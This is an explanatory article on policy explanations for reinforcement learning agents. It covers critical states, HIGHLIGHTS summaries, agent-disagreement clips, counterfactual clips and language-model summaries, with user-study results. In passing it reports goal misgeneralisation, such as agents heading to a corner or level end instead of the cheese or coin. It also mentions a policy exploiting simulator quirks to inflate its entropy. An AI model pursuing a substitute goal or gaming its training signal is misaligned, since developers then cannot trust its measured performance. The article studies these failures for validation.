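# Using policy explanations to check how reinforcement learning agents will behave at test time

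## What does a developer need to know before releasing a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated warehouse, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell what it will do by looking at its parameters.

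A developer can measure how much reward a policy collects in training, but before release they also need to predict how it will act at test time, after training, when conditions may have changed. Policy explanations are one source of such predictions. A policy explanation is any account of a policy, in clips, rules, images or words, meant to help a person understand or predict what the policy does.

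### A world of twelve cells

Researchers often study these questions in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of square cells. One example has three rows and four columns. The agent starts in the top-left cell, and the goal is the top-right cell. The state, s, is the cell the agent occupies. In every state, the action, a, can be up, down, left or right. If the agent moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.1. The episode ends after 20 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

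A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose training has produced a policy that moves right everywhere in the top row. Running it produces a trajectory, or rollout, which is the sequence of states and actions. Here the agent moves right three times. The trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8, and no policy can do better from that start.

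The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In the start cell, "right" has a Q-value of 0.8. The Q-value of "down" depends on what the policy does in the row below. If the policy takes the agent straight back up, the detour adds two moves and the value is 0.6. If the agent gets stuck there until time runs out, the value is −2.0.

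Chance usually plays a part, both in the policy and in the environment, so a policy produces a whole distribution of trajectories. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's tutorial on the subject, gives the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

p(τ|π) = p₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here p₀ is the distribution of start states, and P, the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The expected return is the average of the returns R(τ), each weighted by the probability of its trajectory:

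J(π) = Σ p(τ|π) R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

(Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The twelve-cell grid does without one.)

Training shapes only the policy, π, which is one of the three factors that multiply to give a trajectory's probability. The other two, the start states and the dynamics, can change after release while the network stays the same. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem, in which the policy is fixed but the probabilities of its trajectories differ between training and test. The paper gives the example of a larger grid divided into rooms. A well-trained agent that always starts in the top-left room may take almost the same route to the goal every time, so its training rollouts never enter the top-right room, where it starts at test time.

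### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two policies for the twelve-cell grid show how much this can matter. Both move right in the top row, but in the eight cells below it, π_up always moves up and π_down always moves down. Their expected returns under three sets of conditions are as follows.

| Conditions | π_up | π_down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training: start at top left | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New start: bottom left | 0.6 | −2.0 |
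| Slippery floor: one move right in ten drops the agent a row instead | about 0.73 | about 0.04 |

From the bottom-left cell, π_up reaches the goal in five moves, while π_down pushes against the bottom wall until the episode ends. On the slippery floor, the agent has a 0.9³, or 72.9%, chance of making three moves in a row without slipping. In the remaining episodes it slides into the middle row. π_up then climbs back and tries again, but π_down never returns. The agent starts on the slippery floor in the same cell as in training, so the change in dynamics was enough to bring it into unfamiliar cells.

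The training score could not have distinguished these policies. Expected return weights each trajectory by its probability, and trajectories through the lower cells have probability zero in training, so a policy's actions there do not affect the score. With four actions in each of the eight lower cells, 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies share the top-row behaviour, and all of them are optimal by the training score.

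In machine learning, this problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if many distinct models can achieve equivalent performance on held-out data from the training distribution. A pipeline that selects models only by that performance returns an arbitrary one of them. More held-out data from the same distribution would not distinguish them, because every further episode from the top-left cell would also give 0.8.

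The figure of 65,536 overstates the problem in one respect. An agent makes exploratory moves during learning, so it probably visited the lower cells at some point. A network also uses the same parameters in all cells, so what it learns in one affects its behaviour in others, and many of the 65,536 policies are very unlikely to result from training. But somebody has to check that the training process does make them unlikely, because trained agents have failed after small changes to their environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard deep learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, in a grid where the agent must cross a bridge to get past a lake of lava. Training used a single layout, and the test layout moved the bridge up or down by one cell. The average returns in the test layout were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some of the agents ran straight into the lava, and others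 bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning now succeed in this environment, so the task is possible. Still, a good score on the training layout would not have told a developer whether an agent would succeed in the test layout.

It is also not enough for training to include the revealing situations occasionally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a policy of going to the corner earns as much reward there as a policy of going to the cheese. They call these mazes non-distinguishing because every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal (the corner) is also optimal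 for the true goal (the cheese).

Their first theorem rests on a short calculation. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the training mazes is distinguishing. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within ε of it, where ε is at least α, it may stop at the corner policy. If a fraction β of the mazes is distinguishing after release, and the corner policy loses more than C in each, its average loss exceeds βC. With α at 1%, β at 100% and C at one half, a shortfall of at most 0.01 in training becomes one of more than 0.5 at test time.

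The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the experiments. Under standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a second environment, with a dish in place of the corner, 1% was enough. Training methods that seek out mazes where the agent does badly needed fewer mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but they could also fail when such mazes were very rare or absent.

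The usual remedy is to test the agent in environments kept apart from training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the generalisation gap, the difference between performance in the training environments and in the test environments. This measure is useful, but only for the environments somebody thought to include. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wibowo, Santos and colleagues identify five parts of a single interaction step that can change, and warn that strong performance under one change does not establish robustness under another. In the twelve-cell grid, π_down would show no gap on a test set made up of new start cells in the top row.

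### Next action, success, or goal

"How will it behave?" can mean several things, and an explanation that answers one version may be useless for another.

A developer may want to know what the agent will do next in a particular state. This depends only on the policy. If the floor becomes slippery, π_down still chooses "right" in the top row, so anyone who already knew this can still predict the action. Frost and colleagues tested longer-range predictions of this kind by showing people a situation from the test environment and three possible continuations, only one of which came from the agent.

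Whether the agent succeeds from a given start depends on the environment's dynamics as well as its actions. Someone who knows which action π_down takes in every cell still has to work out how the slippery floor affects those actions to find that it fails in about 27% of episodes. A person can also predict the outcome correctly but be wrong about the behaviour, for instance by expecting the agent to wander about when it pushes steadily against a wall. Frost and colleagues therefore made predicting the outcome a separate task, in which people saw a test situation and guessed whether the agent would end at its goal.

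A developer also needs to know the agent's goal, meaning the outcome its behaviour tends towards across many states. This matters most when the agent is competent, because a developer who knew only that it moves skilfully would expect it to succeed. The mouse that runs to an empty corner navigates well, as did a well-known agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. Both agents kept their abilities in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

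An agent's training score doesn't determine how it will behave in new situations, but that behaviour can still be regular enough for a short description to capture much of it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on a single object and others on two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training constrained these choices. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did. These are toy mazes, but the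 result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain policies.

### The kinds of explanation

The field that produces such descriptions is called explainable reinforcement learning, and it has no agreed classification of its methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by what the explanation refers to: features of the input, important states, influential training data, or the model itself. Milani and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, use separate categories for the features behind a decision, the learning process and environment that led to it, and long-term behaviour.

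In practice, a developer will come across several kinds of policy explanation. Some are clips of the agent's behaviour, chosen because the moment seems important or the situation is unusual. Others are readable rules, such as decision trees, which either serve as the policy from the beginning or imitate a trained neural network, in which case they are called a surrogate policy. Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that most affect the output. Other methods examine the network's internal activity directly.

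The most important distinction for release is between explaining one decision (a local explanation) and explaining a whole policy (a global explanation). In the twelve-cell grid, "It moved right because the goal lies to the right" is a local explanation of the first move. It fits both π_up and π_down equally well, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. "Right in the top row, down everywhere else" is a global explanation, and it makes the problem immediately visible. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a complete policy explanation as a human-readable function that represents the agent's policy, and uses a decision tree as that function. It compares this with a contrastive explanation, which describes only how the policy differs from one the reader already knows.

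### Three conditions for a useful explanation

An explanation can support a decision to release an agent only if it accurately describes the policy, covers the states the agent will encounter, and leads its reader to predict the agent's behavior correctly.

An explanation's agreement with the policy is called fidelity. One can measure a surrogate policy's fidelity by counting how often it picks the same action as the original. For explanations that mark certain features or states as critical, Cheng and colleagues describe the common test, which is to remove what the explanation marks and see whether the agent's performance drops substantially. The result depends on which states one tests. For example, the rule "right in the top row, up everywhere else" agrees with π_down in every cell visited during training but in none of the others.

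Coverage is the share of test-time situations that the explanation gives information about. A recording of π_down's three moves to the goal has perfect fidelity because the agent made those moves, but it contains no information about the lower rows. Any of the 65,536 policies would have produced the same recording. Cheng and colleagues note a related weakness in methods that use recorded trajectories to learn which states are important. These methods are limited in judging states that the recordings do not contain. Full coverage is easy in a grid of twelve cells but infeasible for an agent that sees camera images, so the developer of such an agent has to decide which situations are likely or dangerous enough to need an explanation.

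Even a faithful explanation that covers many situations may not help people predict what an agent will do. A decision tree with ten thousand branches could reproduce a policy exactly but be too large for a person to use. Ten clips of easy successes could persuade someone that the agent always succeeds. A developer can measure whether an explanation helps by asking people, with and without it, to predict what the agent will do in situations they have not seen, then comparing their predictions with what the agent does.

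### Validation, proof and trust

All this serves validation, which means confirming through objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The US standards agency NIST takes this definition from the international standard ISO 9000. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on evaluating AI points out that validation requires knowing the use case and its context. In the same document, verification means checking whether a system meets the specification its builders worked from. A system can pass verification and still be unsuitable for its intended use if the specification was wrong.

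Formal verification is narrower and much stricter, requiring a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a policy satisfies a stated property for every state in a given set. In the twelve-cell grid, a program could check all eleven cells other than the goal and prove that π_up reaches the goal from each of them in at most five moves. The proof would hold for the dynamics written into it, but would not show whether the real floor is slippery. According to NIST's outline, formal verification is generally not achievable for large models. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on safety-critical systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats explainability as one part of validation, alongside searching for failures, estimating how probable they are, proving which states a system can reach, and monitoring the system while it runs.

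Users' trust in an agent doesn't show that they can predict its behavior. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) notes that transparency increases confidence in a system, but that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. A clear and attractive explanation of π_down, made entirely from its training runs, would probably raise users' confidence in it. If they then started it from the bottom row, the explanation would have harmed them. Studies that report whether people liked an explanation or felt they understood the agent better measure attitudes, but a developer deciding on release needs to know whether people's predictions were right.

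## Can watching selected moments of behaviour show whether an agent is fit for release?

The most direct way to explain a policy is to let people watch it. But viewers learn almost nothing from hours of a car driving on an empty road, and few would watch long enough to see the seconds that matter. Researchers have therefore written programs that run the agent many times and select a few clips, which together form a policy summary. In user studies, such summaries have helped people choose the better of two agents. A release decision requires predicting what a single agent will do, and there is much less evidence that summaries help with that. Many of the programs also rely on the agent's own estimates of which moments are important.

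### Moments when the choice of action matters

Most decisions barely affect the outcome of a task. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it can speed up slightly or drift a little to one side without consequence, but if the car in front brakes hard, it must slow down at once. They call this second situation a critical state and give two definitions of the term that a computer can apply.

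One definition uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how random its choice is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a chosen threshold. This only works if the policy acts randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy with one fixed action for each state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as success.

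The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold t:

maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

The left-hand side is the return the agent expects to lose by picking one action at random instead of the best one. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.8 and 9.9, the mean is 9.9 and the expected loss is only 0.1. If the values are 10, 0 and 1, the mean is about 3.67 and the expected loss is about 6.33. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice than the entropy version, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at some limit, a policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing how the car turns.

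The gap between the best and average Q-values can reveal differences between policies that a recording doesn't show. In the start cell of the twelve-cell grid, π_up has Q-values of 0.8 for right, 0.7 for up and for left, and 0.6 for down, so the gap is 0.1. π_down has the same values except for down, which is −2.0, and its gap is 0.75. The two policies make the same moves from this cell, but a developer who learned that a single step down would be a disaster for π_down would have good reason to ask why it couldn't step back up. The gap is only reliable if the Q-values are accurate, and the agent can only learn the value of down by trying it.

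### From important states to a highlight reel

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm of that name which turns important states into short videos. They define importance as the difference between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

This gives 0.2 and 10 for the two sets of Q-values above. A single terrible action is enough to make a state important. For example, with values of 10, 10, 10 and 0, importance is 10, although three of the four actions are equally good and Huang's gap is only 2.5. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

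With the settings from their experiments, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the agent in the simulator, always keeping the latest 40 states in memory.
2. At each step, compute the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add a clip of this moment. If it already has five, add the clip only if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
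4. Record ten more states, so that the clip shows both what led to the moment and what followed.
5. Wait until 50 steps have passed before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after 50 simulated games.

The five most important moments may be nearly identical, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A moderately important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

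Amir and Amir tested both versions on three agents that played Pac-Man after 200, 400 and 2,000 games of training, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Clips from the start of play misled people who compared the weakest agent with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, but made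 no significant difference for the other pairs.

These are good results for choosing between agents. But a developer may have only one candidate, and the better of two agents can still be unfit for release. The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly beat random clips in one comparison, but people were no more confident with it there. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

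### Trust in Pong and on the highway

Huang and colleagues asked whether seeing critical states leads people to trust an agent when they should and intervene otherwise. Their first study used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states, constructed by hand to contain at most one kind of error. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that wasn't critical (a milder error in one than in the other), and one showed the paddle making a wrong move. A sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of its games. The 72 participants, about twelve per group, rated their trust and said whether they would take control in each of six situations.

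Only the wrong move clearly lowered trust. People who saw it gave the policy significantly worse ratings on all three questions than people who saw the correct set, and they took control significantly more often in two of the six situations. A missing or extra critical state did not significantly lower the ratings. People who saw those errors took control somewhat more often, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still took control in critical situations similar to ones they had just watched the policy handle well.

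The second study used trained policies in a highway simulator. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 steps on average. Policy B had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640 steps. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The crash rates were similar, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A handled. To choose what to show, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, kept the most critical tenth of the states, sorted these into ten clusters of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. The 60 participants saw both policies through critical states, random states or a one-minute recording, depending on their group.

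People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Those who had seen critical states also gave A higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant. Of their ratings, only agreement with the policy about which states were critical differed significantly between A and B.

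Ten well-chosen moments therefore revealed a difference that was barely visible in the crash rates. But the analysis pooled seven critical driving situations, so it doesn't show that people intervened in the particular ones where B fails. Seeing critical states also raised trust in both policies, making people less inclined than the other two groups to take control from either A or B. Some of that extra trust may have been misplaced for B, which still failed in simple traffic.

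### Dangers missing from the agent's own estimates

The agent's Q-values determine which moments appear in these summaries. If a self-driving car has not learned that red lights matter, it will assign similar Q-values to stopping and driving on, and the summary will probably contain no red lights. Amir and Amir concede that low-quality agents may fail to recognise states that people consider important. Their participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other clips only for the best-trained agent. One explanation they offer is that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values, although those agents also had fewer skills to show. If inaccurate Q-values are the reason, the method works worst on the agents that most need checking.

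Even with perfectly accurate Q-values, both measures would miss states in which the policy is bound to fail, because they compare single actions on the assumption that the policy carries on as usual afterwards. In the bottom-left cell of the twelve-cell grid, for example, all four actions have a Q-value of −2.0 under π_down, because whatever the agent does first, it then gets stuck at the bottom until time runs out. With no difference between the actions, neither measure would ever select this cell, although π_down always fails there.

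Huang and colleagues respond to the problem of unrecognised dangers by arguing that a person can notice what is missing from the clips. Suppose a supervisor has watched a car's critical states and approved its actions. If she later meets a situation she doesn't consider critical, the car's action doesn't matter to her. If both she and the car's policy consider the situation critical, she has already approved the action. If she considers it critical but didn't see it among the clips, she should take control. For example, if the clips show pedestrians on a crosswalk but none crossing elsewhere, she should be ready to brake for a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

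The viewer has to know the task well enough to list its dangers, remember which ones never appeared, and work out from a few examples what else the policy would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues call this burden the main drawback of their approach. In the highway study, ten states represented a thousand. A danger could be missing because the policy overlooked it, because it never came up in the run, or because the program had grouped it with something else, and a viewer couldn't tell which. The Pong study used a very simple game with only two critical states, yet people rated the policy whose set lacked one of them no worse than the policy whose set had both. Listing the dangers before watching would help, but a developer with such a list could test the agent in each dangerous situation instead.

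### Where two agents disagree

Comparing two agents can also reveal telling moments. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two good agents may have the same most important states and act identically in them, so separate summaries look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere. Their algorithm lets one agent play while checking at every step which action the other would take. When the two disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it ends up. It then rewinds to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the agent in control determines which parts of the environment they reach.

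Many disagreements are trivial, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which two agents alternate between opposite actions. They disagree at every step, yet the states they reach hardly differ. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by their results. They rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, define the value V of a state as the sum of both agents' estimates, and compare the last states that the two agents reach:

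importance = |V(last state of agent 1) − V(last state of agent 2)|

This partly addresses the problem of unrecognised dangers. Suppose agent 1 ends up in a state that it values at 0.9 and agent 2 values at 0.1, while both value agent 2's final state at 0.9. The importance is |1.0 − 1.8| = 0.8, so the danger counts even though agent 1 doesn't recognise it. But if each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.1, the sums are equal and the importance is zero. The formula therefore discards the cases where the agents' valuations differ most. Two agents with similar training may also fail to recognise the same dangers.

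Amitai and Amir tested the method on three agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Among 74 participants, those who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, for all three pairs of agents. The version of HIGHLIGHTS used in the comparison ranks states by the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. Some participants who saw its summaries thought the strongest agent was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which the frog jumped between logs.

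A second study asked 45 people which of two driving agents gave more priority to a factor such as speed or distance from other cars. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for only one of the two pairs of agents. Amitai and Amir attribute that advantage mostly to bad luck in the HIGHLIGHTS clips, which showed one agent only in the bottom lane. So there is better evidence that disagreement clips help people find the stronger agent than that they show what an agent prioritises. Before release, developers would probably most naturally use the method to compare a new version with an older one whose behaviour they already know.

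### Common, rare, good and bad moments

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) select moments by several criteria, some of which don't involve Q-values. Their program counts how often the agent visits each state, to find common and rare situations. It measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions, to find situations where the agent is certain or uncertain. It also finds states with a higher or lower value than all the states that can follow them, and likely routes from a low point to a high point.

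Researchers built three Frogger agents with known characteristics. A well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second agent reached only level 2.0 because it saw cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. For the third, they raised the penalty for dying in the river to 10,000, twice the size of the reward for reaching a lily pad. This agent never drowned in 2,000 test games, but never left the first level. They compared 11 kinds of summary of the agents' behaviour and analysed answers from 77 of the 82 people they recruited. Participants judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

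Clips of only good or only bad moments gave people the wrong impression. Clips of low points and rare situations could make all three agents look equally prone to failure. Sequeira and Gervasio measured how far people's relative ratings of the agents diverged from the agents' actual performance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With clips of common situations, the divergence was 0.00 when people judged which agents could reach advanced levels, but 0.73 when they judged which agents needed help. With rare situations, it was 0.92 and 0.03. A mixture of common and rare situations gave 0.06 on both questions. A summary with one clip of every kind gave 0.52 on advanced levels and left people least confident, so more variety didn't always help.

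None of the 11 summaries properly explained the agent that feared water. People thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was that it would not jump onto the logs. This is worrying for anyone validating an agent, because the cause was a badly chosen reward, which a developer would hope to catch. HIGHLIGHTS might have done better. This agent's Q-value for jumping into the river was far below that of any other action, so the riverbank should rank as very important. A missing fear would not produce such a gap in the Q-values.

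### Clips chosen to help people predict

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, dispense with importance and choose examples from which a viewer could reconstruct the rest of the policy. Their program looks for a set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

Here M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂(T, M) is the policy the viewer would infer from the examples under that model, and ρ measures how similar the inferred policy is to the real one. They considered two models. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer first works out the agent's goal, then expects it to do whatever serves that goal.

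This study tested prediction directly by showing 147 people a summary and asking them to predict the agent's action in nine states they had not seen. In one task, the agent chose between four drug combinations in a simulation of HIV treatment, with the medical names disguised. In this task, 78% of participants described reasoning by similarity. Participants who saw examples chosen for that kind of reasoning predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for those whose examples suited reasoning about goals. In the other task, a gridworld with coloured tiles, the type of summary made almost no difference (38% and 37%). People who described reasoning about goals in the gridworld got 66% right and those who relied on similarity got 27%, but these groups were small and their members had chosen their own approach.

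Matching the examples to the viewer can therefore help, if the developer knows how the viewer will reason. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the gridworld, so the summaries did help people predict the agent's actions, but even the better HIV group was wrong more than half the time. In simulations, a computer that used the matching model predicted 67% to 100% of the same actions, so the examples contained much more information than people extracted from them.

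### Summaries written by language models

A language model can do some of this interpretation for the viewer. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) turns each observation and action into a sentence, gives the model a log of many episodes, and asks it to describe the policy. It generates several summaries and picks one that is neither too generic nor too specific, judged by its distance from the average of them all. The published version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), handles very long logs by summarising them in parts and then summarising the summaries. Both versions used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

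The generated summaries improve on clips because they can draw on 50 episodes at once and don't depend on the agent's Q-values. To check their accuracy, Admoni and colleagues asked experts to watch two minutes of video per agent and write their own descriptions. On average, the summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. For one agent, every expert who judged it rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls. Agreement with people who had watched a short video is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with the policy's actions.

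In a study of 192 people by Admoni and colleagues, 75.5% preferred the text summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three short recordings of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For one agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident.

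Fluent summaries can also go beyond what the log supports. In one summary, an agent was described as one that "consistently avoids lava, demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". The agent did avoid lava in the recorded episodes, but its "awareness" is a guess about why, and a developer could easily read it as a prediction that the agent will avoid lava elsewhere. The bridge test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* showed that this prediction would be unsafe.

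## Can showing an agent in unfamiliar situations predict how it will do there?

Clips from an agent's own rollouts cannot show situations that it never gets into by itself. If test conditions will put the agent in such situations, a developer can put it there beforehand and watch what it does. Frost and colleagues built an explanation method on this idea and tested whether it helps people predict behaviour at test time. People who watched clips made with this method recognised the agent's behaviour far better than people who watched ordinary clips, but still only about as well as chance. Other researchers generate unfamiliar situations with image or video models, and recent work on robots has checked predictions made this way against hundreds of real trials.

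### Steering the agent off its usual path

The method needs an additional policy, the exploration policy, which takes the agent to places it would not normally visit. A program makes each clip as follows.

1. Run the agent's own policy in the training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let the exploration policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps.
3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy for the rest of the episode.
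4. Show the viewer a video of this last part.

The state in which the agent regains control is called a counterfactual state, because the agent did not get there by itself. In the twelve-cell grid, a clip could start in any of eleven cells, and a single clip from any of the eight below the top row is enough to tell π_down from π_up.

A simulator could also place the agent in random states, but many of the states it can represent could never arise in practice, and these are often hard to filter out. An exploration policy makes only legal moves, so every state it finds is reachable, at least in the training environment.

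Frost and colleagues want the trajectories in the clips to be distributed like those at test time:

p_expl(τ|φ,θ) ≈ p_test(τ|θ)

θ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy and φ for those of the exploration policy. If the policy and the dynamics stay the same after release, it is enough to match the start states, so that p₀_expl(s) ≈ p₀_test(s).

Developers rarely know the test-time start states in advance, so by default the method treats all reachable states as equally likely. A developer who knows more can narrow this down, for instance to states within a certain distance of those seen in training. Narrowing would matter in any large environment, because a few random clips would miss most of it. Ten clips spread at random over four equal rooms have a 6% chance of missing a particular room, but with a hundred rooms the chance is 90%.

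### Worse than guessing

The experiments used a gridworld with four connected rooms. Participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random training clips, another saw training clips containing the agent's most critical states (those with the lowest entropy), and a third saw clips that began in counterfactual states.

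One task was to pick the real continuation out of three. The agent in this task had trained from the top-left room and usually failed when it started in the test room. The other task was to predict whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Clips | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64% |
| Counterfactual states | 36.4% | 69% |
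| Pure guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

People who saw random clips picked the real continuation in only about four of their hundred answers, probably in large part because one of the false continuations came from a policy that always succeeds. Participants had just watched the agent do well in the top-left room, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The clips were accurate, but viewers who generalized from them did worse than people who had seen no clips would have done. However, the researchers had chosen an agent that fails in the test room, and the same assumption would have led people to the right answer if the agent had done well there.

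Counterfactual clips were significantly better than both alternatives in this task, but each group had only ten people. With a hundred answers, the margin of error around 36.4% is at least nine percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with guessing among the three continuations. A viewer who understood only that the agent fails in the test room could have ruled out the successful continuation and guessed between the other two, for an expected score of 50%. The average participant scored lower, even though the clips included examples from that room.

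The differences in the other task were not significant, with 17 to 21 people per group. This task used two agents. One could succeed only from the top-left room, and the other only from the bottom-right. If the questions were spread evenly over the four rooms, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

It is hard to say whether professionals would do better or worse with the method. Agent developers know more about how policies fail than people recruited online, and they could take time to study the clips. But the experiment was also easy. The environment was simple, only the starting room changed, and the researchers programmed the exploration policy by hand to pick a reachable cell at random and walk to it. In a complex environment, the exploration policy would have to be learned, and it might miss whole regions. In *Explaining robot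 policies*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) conclude that exploratory states are more effective when test conditions differ from training. However, that conclusion compares them with other clips, which were easy to beat in the four-room study.

### Which changes the clips can anticipate

The study tested only one kind of change, a new start state that the agent could also have reached in training. Frost and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change and discuss whether their clips should help with each.

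| Shift | Change at test time | Should the clips help? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent starts in a new but reachable state | Yes | The exploration policy can take the agent to the same state, and what follows is the same |
| B | The agent starts in a state that was unreachable in training | Probably not | No clip can begin there |
| C | The environment looks slightly different, for instance because a piece of wall is missing | Yes, if the network's internal representation barely changes | The agent acts as if the wall were still there |
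| D | The dynamics change everywhere | Probably not | The same start leads to a very different trajectory |
| E | The dynamics change in a few states | Partly | Viewers can't foresee the change, but they can predict what the agent does afterwards |

The slippery floor in the twelve-cell grid is close to shift E, and clips from the lower rows show what each policy does after a slip.

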